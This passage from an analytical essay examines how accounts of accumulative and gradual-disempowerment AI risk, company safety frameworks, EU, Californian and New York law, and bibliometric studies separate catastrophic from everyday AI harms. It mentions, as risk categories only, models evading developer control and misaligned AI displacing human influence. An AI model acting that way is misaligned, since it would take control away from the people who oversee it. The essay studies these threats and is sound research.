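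Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", named after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack networked refrigerators and mirrors to steal identities. Democracies spy on their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments preoccupied with crises at home can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

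The scenario is less gradual than the hypothesis. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is more than a modest shock, and the threats in 2040 include small laboratories using AI to develop deadlier pathogens, which most people would already consider a catastrophic danger. The everyday harms mostly prevent recovery, so they are risk factors in Ord's sense, though large ones. The scenario does not show whether they could bring about a collapse if the trigger were only an ordinary recession or a local power cut.

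It is also unclear whether the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid does show that disruption can spread worldwide, but most economies and supply chains recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that a worse disruption would be permanent.

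In a footnote, Kasirzadeh grants that not all social or ethical risks have existential implications. So even if everyday harms can't be separated from catastrophic ones by cause, they may still divide into those that damage what people need in an emergency, such as trustworthy public information, and those that affect only their victims, probably including most insults. Hate speech, for instance, is on her list of social risks but isn't one of the risks that MISTER stands for. This division would be hard to draw, though. One forged video does little to public trust, but ten million might do a great deal, so a harm could move from one group to the other just by becoming common. She leaves setting thresholds to later work.

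She also recommends different remedies for the two pathways. For the decisive pathway, she recommends central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For the accumulative pathway, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they track risks to the whole banking system.

### A toy model of resilience

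Whether damage builds up to a collapse depends on how fast people repair it. A toy model makes this easier to see. It is the author's own, and its numbers are invented. Let R be a society's resilience, which starts at 1, and suppose that the society collapses if R falls below 0.4. In each period AI does an amount of damage d, and people restore a fraction r of whatever resilience is missing:

R(next) = R − d + r(1 − R)

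If r = 0.10 and d = 0.05, R falls to 0.95 in the first period and to 0.905 in the second, when people restore a tenth of the missing 0.05. Repair increases as R falls, so R levels off where repair equals damage. There, r(1 − R) = d, so R = 1 − d/r, which here is 0.5. The society ends up much weaker but never collapses, however long the damage continues. If d is 0.07 instead, R falls toward 0.3 and crosses the threshold in the 19th period.

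| Damage d | Recovery r | Level R heads for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | No collapse |
| 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Collapse in period 19 |
| 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.42 | No collapse |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.375 | Collapse in period 39 |
| 0.05 | 0 | None, R keeps falling | Collapse in period 13 |

A small change in recovery reverses either result. The society collapses whenever d is more than 0.6 times r. With no recovery, any damage eventually leads to collapse. People who argue that small harms must eventually add up to a disaster are tacitly assuming almost no recovery.

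The model can also include triggering shocks. A society that has settled at R = 0.5 collapses if a single shock lowers R by more than 0.1. If everyday damage were 0.03 per period instead of 0.05, R would settle at 0.7, and a shock would have to be three times as large to cause collapse. So reducing everyday harm could prevent a catastrophe even if everyday harm would never have caused one on its own.

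The equation assumes that a weak society repairs itself as readily as a strong one. Kasirzadeh would dispute this, since she expects the capacity for correction to decline. If repair depends on working institutions, the last term could become rR(1 − R), which creates a tipping point even though none was explicitly added. With r = 0.20, R settles at about 0.57 when damage is 0.049 per period, but eventually falls to zero when damage is 0.051. During that fall, R spends more than a hundred periods between 0.6 and 0.4, and an observer might well conclude that it had stabilised.

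Two published models of human skill have similar tipping points. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), a user can finish a task faster with AI while building up less ability to adapt, and if that ability falls below a minimum, it declines towards zero. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people relearn lost skills at a rate that depends on how much skill they have left, so those who have lost nearly everything hardly recover. The paper says this irreversibility emerges from the mathematics and is not an assumption, but it follows from the learning rule, which is itself assumed. The paper also says that the evidence supports the rates at which skills decay but not the existence of a threshold. One test it proposes is whether people who stop using AI regain their skills as readily as they lost them.

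### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues offer a reason why recovery might fail. Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

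In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas wanted the wages, and she has money to spend because somebody wants her work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, but AI may compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work. People might then stay prosperous on dividends or state benefits while most economic activity came to serve purposes other than their own. In a worse version, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

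Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States had a reason to extend schooling and political rights because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, as a sign of what happens when this dependence weakens. Citizens of these states pay little tax and take less part in politics, and rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Rentier states are perhaps the best real evidence for the theory, though Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and police sometimes refuse. Automated surveillance and weapons could remove this limit and make revolt much harder.

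The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed human minds to spread, so those that ruined their communities tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and consume much of culture, an ideology hostile to people could survive with few human followers. Grey and Segerie worry instead that values could stop changing. AI systems trained in the 1960s would have absorbed moral defects that many people then did not notice, and a society that relied on those systems might have kept the defects much longer.

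Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state may not keep each other in check, because power in one can do harm in another as easily as good. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. Attempts to help can also backfire. If the state taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their wages, those people come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. *Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that the spiral starts in culture, where people form the values with which they govern everything else. It treats social media as proof that this is already happening, though only experiments can establish how far AI changes what people believe. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in chatbot use, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with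 AI alone.

Unlike the storm of 2040, this process needs no triggering shock, and the power might stay on throughout. But handing over decisions does not by itself make the loss of influence permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules.

The remedies look more like economic policy than security against weapons. A government can try to keep pathogen-design tools away from terrorists, but here the hazard is capable AI, which most people want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* therefore places much of the risk management after deployment, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight, but they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more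 profit a rule makes firms give up, the more reason they have to evade it.

### Resistance and reform

People in these accounts do surprisingly little to resist. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and none that would slow the decline. He attributes this omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. The many historical counterexamples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may organise better than the Luddites did, since many are highly skilled professionals.

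He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, as Kulveit and colleagues suppose. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, so AI should spread at different speeds and with different results. A prediction that AI will take over could also provoke people to prevent it, unlike a rumour that a bank is failing, which can make the bank fail. Jedlička calls an upheaval set off by the mere anticipation of superhuman AI a "social singularity".

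These accounts include some stabilising feedback, so the charge that they contain only harmful feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh draws her accumulative pathway as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and she leaves open how to tell when negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, regulation and revolution, and argue that AI would weaken each. For example, a union has little leverage over an employer who doesn't need its members. But neither account works out how strong resistance would be or when it would come, and Jedlička is right that the outcome depends on this.

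The toy model represents resistance as a rise in recovery, r. With d = 0.07, R drops below 0.5 in period 12. If people then raise r from 0.10 to 0.12, R levels off at about 0.42 and the society survives. Raising r to only 0.11 delays the collapse by a few periods, and waiting until period 19 to act is too late.

Jedlička's examples don't establish that resistance would be strong enough. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the Hollywood writers still had labour that the studios needed. He accepts that some futures may end in disempowerment, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee another. Conflict also need not lead to recovery, since some of the futures he considers plausible include revolution or war, which could do more damage than the AI systems that provoked them.

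Reform could also disappoint. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes "legitimacy laundering", in which an agency sets up a formal channel for objections to its automated decisions, appears accountable, and so feels free to automate more. This is conjecture about the future, but it is a reason not to count every complaints procedure as repair.

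### Who would lose power

Other critics accept that AI might end most paid work but doubt that humanity as a whole would lose control. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the theory, argues that somebody will own the machines. If people own them, the income goes to people, and if AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax away more than half of it. People with money would still decide which cultural works found buyers. Power would therefore probably pass from ordinary citizens to a small number of investors, executives and officials. For this group to lose power too, the AI systems would probably have to be misaligned, meaning that they don't pursue what their owners want. Otherwise the owners could ask a truthful AI adviser whether they were about to lose control, and stop if they were. The notes estimate that well-aligned AI disempowering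 everyone is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

If this is right, gradual disempowerment is mostly a route to dangers people already worry about. It would still connect everyday economic change with catastrophe, because a permanent oligarchy would be a catastrophe for nearly everyone outside it.

*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, by a co-author of the original theory, compares objections of this kind to a shell game. When people are asked what happens if wages disappear, they answer that the state will redistribute income. When asked why a state that doesn't need its citizens would do so, they appeal to democratic culture, and when asked about culture, they go back to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable, but it relies on another institution staying healthy while the same process weakens all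 of them. Defenders of the theory add that ownership is worth only as much as the state's willingness to enforce it, and that someone can hold formal power with little real control. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in it. Sceptics answer that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, which is closer to Jedlička's picture than to a slow, unnoticed decline.

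Marginal Revolution's blog post *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) raises a different objection, that checks and balances should last because AI systems in China and America are unlikely to collude against people. It compares this to the position of a lone individual, who has almost no bargaining power against a united society, although societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. This would be a good reply to a theory about conspiracy, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a process driven by competition, which rivalry between AI systems might even speed up. The individual is also safe today partly because rival employers and politicians want her work or support, and the theory predicts that they will want it less.

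*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a type of company for AI agents, replies that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to keep the vote, but doubt that it would still matter much once the government no longer needed voters for anything else.

### From a possible route to a likely one

Adding detail to a scenario won't settle these disputes, because detail makes the scenario easier to picture but, if anything, less probable. If a pathway has five steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the last, the chance of completing it is only 17%. There may be many pathways, which would raise the overall chance of catastrophe, but nobody knows how many there are or has measured the chance of any step. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may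 be so, but nobody has observed either kind of catastrophe, and equal ignorance about the two is not evidence that either is likely.

She hopes that computer simulations will help support the hypothesis. A simulation can reveal consequences that its designers did not expect, as when the altered equation above produced its own tipping point. But researchers still have to supply the rates of damage and repair, and the repair rate determines the result. They could measure parts of it, such as how long an agency takes to correct an automated error, or whether trust returns after people learn that a video was forged. Until they do, the models can show that everyday harms could lead to catastrophe, but can't reliably estimate how likely that is.

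## How laws and company frameworks draw the line

Companies and legislatures have had to separate catastrophic harms from others before anyone has measured how fast societies recover. A company about to release a model needs a rule its staff can apply right away, and a law needs one a court can enforce. If a workable test exists, it is probably in their documents. But the people who wrote them also had other aims, since companies want to sell products and officials can leave some harms to other departments.

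### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which model capabilities need special safeguards, sets the most explicit test. It applies to "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other policies, and says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

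OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be *plausible*, so that someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm. It must be *measurable*, so that tests of a model can closely track the potential for that harm. It must be *severe* by the definition above. It must be *net new*, so that nobody could have brought about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be *instantaneous or irremediable*, which means that people feel it at once or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

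OpenAI's April 2025 list has three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a new agent comparable to the most dangerous known ones, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

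These thresholds describe what a model can do, and none of them includes a number of deaths. OpenAI has to decide before any harm happens, so it could hardly use a death count. The figure of thousands of deaths therefore matters mainly when OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track, and at that stage the deaths are hypothetical.

Severity alone is also not enough to put a capability on the tracked list. A nuclear explosion would clearly be a catastrophe, yet OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a second list, of "research categories", partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The tracked list contains dangers that OpenAI considers severe and can also test for, so a harm's absence from it doesn't show that the harm is an everyday one.

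A harm meets the last criterion if it is either fast or irremediable. Gradual disempowerment is slow but might be irremediable, so it could qualify. It would be less likely to meet the other criteria, because there is no agreed way to measure it in a model, and people who lost their influence while growing richer would suffer neither deaths nor economic damage.

### Why persuasion left the list

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion. Its Critical threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest. OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025), so it would have had to hold back a model rated above medium for persuasion until it reduced the risk. The 2025 version removed that condition and did not include persuasion even as a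 research category.

OpenAI said that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria for inclusion. It still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates people who use them for influence operations. It also sits on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops standards for recording where media came from, and has supported state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

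The framework doesn't specify which criterion persuasion fails. "Net new" would be a weak reason to exclude it, because an old kind of outcome counts as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost, and hardly any campaign in 2021 could have afforded a long personal conversation with each of ten million voters. Measurability is a better reason, because researchers can test whether a chatbot changes people's minds about an issue, but such tests reveal little about whether a campaign using it would change an election. The biggest obstacles are probably severity and the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. A stolen election kills nobody directly and has no obvious dollar value, and voters can usually choose differently next time. If severity is measured only in deaths, injuries and dollars, even the permanent loss of honest elections might not count as severe.

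In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion. But he argued that society could not cope with a model at the old Critical threshold, and that such a framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems. He also asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to assess the company's reasoning. Its answer was that the reasoning was coherent but strategically unconvincing, and that persuasion should be restored at least as a research category.

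The recommendation is sensible, though a chatbot's opinion proves little. Experiments are needed to show how close any model is to the old Critical threshold, which OpenAI may have thought remote. But research categories exist for cases like this, where the route to severe harm needs more study before anyone can measure it rigorously.

OpenAI also seems to have applied its criteria unevenly. Its list includes self-improvement, which doesn't kill anyone directly either, because a rapid acceleration of AI research could create new dangers faster than the company could identify them, and could threaten human control. Persuasion might do damage just as indirectly, by leaving a public less able to recognise a danger or agree on a response. OpenAI could reply that it can measure the pace of its own research and slow it down, but can't do either with a country's politics. That is a reasonable way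 to divide up work, but it is based on who can apply the remedy rather than on how bad the harm would be.

### A second definition for regulators

OpenAI now also uses another definition. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its obligations under Californian and European law, covers four "systemic" risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

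The newer document covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. If the Preparedness Framework's "thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, its thresholds are about 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, since the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own priorities and the newer document follows the law.

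Even in the newer document, OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. It describes three tiers of capability each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, with examples of what a model at each tier can do, but it describes no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory because the area is new, although its 2023 framework set thresholds for persuasion. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. Regulation has so far made OpenAI recognise manipulation as a systemic risk, but has not led it to set a level of persuasiveness at which it would hold back a release.

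Monitoring makes some sense for influence operations, which may consist of thousands of messages that would each be harmless on their own. No test of the model can reveal who will send them. Monitoring is less suited to preventing help with a pathogen, which could be disastrous the first time someone gets it. It also requires the developer to see how people use the model, so it would do little about a persuasive model that anyone could download and run privately.

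OpenAI may soon change its definitions again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that OpenAI's coming model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that another version of the framework was in preparation.

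According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working at the end of September on a framework to codify its new training practices. The replacement had apparently not arrived by 17 November, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published that day, has the same three tracked categories as the 2025 framework. According to the ratings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models were Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and Astra was also High for self-improvement. The August announcement covered monitoring, alignment and security, and did not mention persuasion.

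During these months, evidence that a model was approaching a Critical threshold helped to slow OpenAI's most important training. A sudden jump in a model's ability to persuade people would not have crossed any threshold, because persuasion was not on the framework's list.

### Google DeepMind and the European Union

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which it revised the following April. As first published, the level applies to a model that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts. The change must occur over the course of interactions with the model and reasonably result in additional expected harm "at severe scale".

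The word "expected" makes this test wider than OpenAI's, because a 1% chance of harming a million people counts as much as certain harm to ten thousand. Google DeepMind also doesn't require the harm to be sudden or irremediable. But "severe scale" and "high-stakes contexts" are so open to judgement that two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether a model had reached the level.

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly still, with no minimum number of deaths. The definition covers only the most capable general-purpose models, which are models that can perform many different tasks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products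 and services built on them. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess four specified risks, the same four that OpenAI's document for regulators covers. They must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society. The Code's examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and democratic processes, and risks from the concentration of power.

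Under the Code, speed, irreversibility and a tendency to set off further harms all help make a risk systemic, but none of them is required. This is close to the idea that catastrophe is a cluster of typical features, much as flight is typical of birds although some birds can't fly. The approach avoids the awkward results of a single test, but a company can't work out in advance how many of the features are enough.

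The Act covers most biased decisions in a separate part, which lists "high-risk" uses of AI regardless of the kind of model involved. These uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, and trying to influence how people vote. The Act also prohibits some manipulative techniques if they cause significant harm. European law therefore has two categories for serious AI harm, one based on the power of the model and the other on what people use it for, and persuasion can fall into both.

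### Harm from a single incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, uses a narrower definition. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that, if done by a person, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft.

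New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damages, and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the 2026 amendments largely adopted California's definition, including the 50-person threshold and the single-incident requirement. Both states' definitions now leave out harm that builds up across separate incidents.

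Requiring a single incident gives a company a definite event to report and an investigator something to reconstruct, and it prevents anyone from reaching the threshold by adding up unrelated accidents over many years. But it excludes almost everything on Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway before the final shock. The requirement is also ambiguous. Suppose that a faulty update makes a medical model recommend the wrong dose, and 60 patients die in 40 hospitals over a month. One could count this as a single incident, because it has one cause, or as 60 incidents, in which case no harm of this kind would ever reach the threshold.

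The list of conduct matters even more. Those 60 deaths would probably fall outside California's definition on either reading, because giving bad medical advice is not on the list. A model that killed the same number of people while evading its developer's control would be covered. California therefore treats harms of the same size differently depending on how they come about, and most of the methods it lists are ones the AI safety community has worried about for years.

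### Discrimination, security and the British institute

A few companies address discrimination and weapons in the same safety framework. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies that had published one. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, includes unlawful discrimination at scale in its framework alongside cyberattacks, weapons and persuasion. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, considers both malicious uses, such as writing malware, and harmful results of ordinary use, such as an illegally discriminatory decision.

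The companies' customers may explain some of this. A bank that buys a model from Cohere is far more likely to face a discrimination lawsuit than to help someone build a biological weapon, so a framework that ignored discrimination would be of little use to the bank. OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable models and have more reason to worry about what their next models could do. If this is right, the frameworks differ partly because the companies face different risks, and the disagreement about what is catastrophic is smaller than it appears. A framework can still cover both kinds of harm without treating them as equally grave. Cohere weighs the likelihood and severity of each harm in the setting where a customer uses the model.

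The British government separated the two kinds of harm when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's 2023 founding plan had included tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination as well as for manipulation and dangerous capabilities. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, and it set up a team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on studying criminal misuse. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, presented the change as the logical next step towards using AI to grow the economy. He also insisted that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with his letter to Parliament assigning bias to other programmes.

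None of the usual tests explains which harms stayed. Fraud stayed although each case typically affects one victim, who may well recover the money, while bias was dropped although it can affect millions. Fraud, child sexual abuse and biological weapons all involve somebody who intends to do harm, and a biased scoring system usually does not. Intent matters for deciding whether the police should be involved, but it is a poor guide to how much harm results, because an official who carelessly approves a bad system can hurt more people than most criminals do.

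OpenAI took persuasion off its list of the gravest risks in the same year that Google DeepMind added it to its own. The British institute kept studying persuasion that year, at least in practice, after giving up bias, and its researchers later ran large experiments on political persuasion.

### Two cases under every definition

Two invented cases make it easier to compare the definitions. In the first, a leading developer releases an unusually persuasive chatbot. A party's supporters secretly use it to hold millions of conversations with voters, and the party wins a national election it would otherwise have lost, but nobody dies. In the second, a welfare agency uses a simple statistical model that wrongly stops payments of $5,000 a year to two million families, most of them from one ethnic minority. The agency takes three years to correct the error, costing the families $30 billion in total.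 The table shows whether each case would fall under each definition, though several rows depend on interpretation.

| Definition | Persuasive model | Biased welfare system | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | No | Persuasion is excluded; the welfare loss is too small and not net new |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | No | Election interference is a listed risk; bias is not |
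| Google DeepMind, manipulation level | Probably | No | Expected harm from changed beliefs |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Probably | No | Only the most capable general-purpose models count |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | No | The same limit; manipulation is a specified risk |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | Neither case involves the listed conduct |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No | No | As in California |
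| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes, if unlawful | Both are listed risks |
| Cohere | Possibly, as malicious use | Yes, if unlawful | Harm in ordinary use counts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No | Bias belongs to other programmes |

The disagreements over the persuasive model come mostly from what each author counts as a loss. European legislators count damage to democratic processes directly. Under SB 53, the election would matter only if it led to deaths, injuries or lost property through conduct on the law's list. If the same chatbot, with the same power over people and no human oversight, had talked them out of $2 billion in a single fraud, California would probably treat the episode as catastrophic, because theft is on the list.

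If the agency had built its welfare system on a frontier model instead of a simple statistical one, the families would have lost the same money, and in Europe the system would still be a high-risk use. But the frontier model's developer might also have to consider discrimination as a possible systemic risk. Dividing harms by technology makes sense for a regulator, who has to assign duties to specific parties, but it would be a strange way to judge how bad the harm is.

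The numerical thresholds decide little, although they look like the most objective part of these definitions. The families' $30 billion loss is thirty times California's figure, yet the case falls outside the law even if lost benefits count as lost property and three years of errors count as one incident. The loss would have to be about seven times larger to reach the Preparedness Framework's $200 billion. Even then, OpenAI would presumably leave the case out, because governments were already wrongly refusing people benefits with the tools of 2021. In nearly every row, the answer depends on a list of capabilities, uses or kinds of conduct drawn up beforehand.

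Companies and officials can apply such lists and mostly know when they have to. The lists also have gaps, most of which leave out the other two borderline harms, epistemic degradation and gradual disempowerment. Epistemic degradation involves no single incident or criminal and has no obvious monetary cost. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every model did only what its owner asked. Of the definitions in the table, the Code of Practice is the most likely to cover either harm, because its examples include democratic processes and concentrated power. But a developer would first have to conclude that its own model contributed enough to the harm to pose a systemic risk, which is difficult when many firms each contribute a small part.

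## Studies of the research literature

Official lists of severe AI risks mostly exclude discrimination, which is left for others to address, and researchers divide their work similarly. Three pairs of researchers have counted and sorted papers to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", and then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers. They called a paper pure if all its keywords came from one list and mixed if it had some from both. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed.

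They then built a network linking people who had written a paper together, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. The two camps are of similar size, so random pairing would put only about half of collaborations within one camp. Yet 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists across their papers.

It seems odd that half of these authors could mix safety and ethics while four-fifths of collaborations stayed within one camp. The way authors were classified may explain this. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and for ethics the figure was 68.2%. For every 100 collaborations between the camps, that means about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. If those are the only kinds of collaboration, 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, stay within a camp. So the calculation apparently had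 no third category, and either left out the mixed authors or assigned each to a camp. If it left them out, the headline figure describes only the less mixed half of the field.

The 51% figure isn't very reliable either. "Interpretability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so an author could be classified as mixed for using one word in one abstract and the other in the next. The lists also divide borderline harms by wording. "Strategic manipulation" counts towards safety and "disinformation" towards ethics, so a paper on mass persuasion could be classified as either.

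Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between safety and ethics researchers are fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from prolific authors, who would lie on many of these paths however the network was divided.

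The divide looks more modest by their measure of distance. Within five steps through the network, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% with random labels. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, so by this measure ethics researchers are no closer to one another than to safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship measures social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between people who never write together.

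### Shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for exchange between AI ethics and AI safety in 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, some of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored nearly all of the papers from 1 to 4 on how directly they engaged with the other field's positions and on how far they brought the two fields' ideas together. Of those scored, 95.4% scored low on both. Of the rest, 72 combined ideas from both fields without engaging with the other field's arguments, 32 mainly attacked the other field, and 59 engaged with the other field's arguments and built something that serves both fields, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging.

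The study describes the 95.4% as disengaged and defines disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the scores can't detect a refusal. Most of the 95.4% is probably ordinary specialisation. A paper on how a language model adds two numbers, for example, has no particular reason to discuss mortgage discrimination.

The scoring is also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, including every paper the model had first placed outside the disengaged group. Their initial agreement with the model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. With only 59 bridging papers, scoring a few papers differently would noticeably change the count, though not the overall pattern.

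AI ethics and AI safety researchers work on many of the same problems. Both study why a model gave a particular answer, though ethics researchers usually want an explanation that a rejected applicant could use, while safety researchers want to monitor and control the model. Both also study how models perform on data unlike their training data. Safety researchers tend to measure how much performance drops, and ethics researchers whether it drops more for some groups of people than for others. Researchers in both fields distrust the benchmarks that developers use to measure their systems, and are concerned about malicious use, the privacy of training data and weak regulation.

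The remedies overlap most strikingly in teaching AI systems human values. Safety researchers have developed ways for a system to use people's behaviour or feedback to learn what they want, and ethics researchers ask which people it should learn from. About a quarter of the bridging papers deal with these learning methods and nearly a third with moral reasoning, compared with about a tenth of disengaged papers for each topic.

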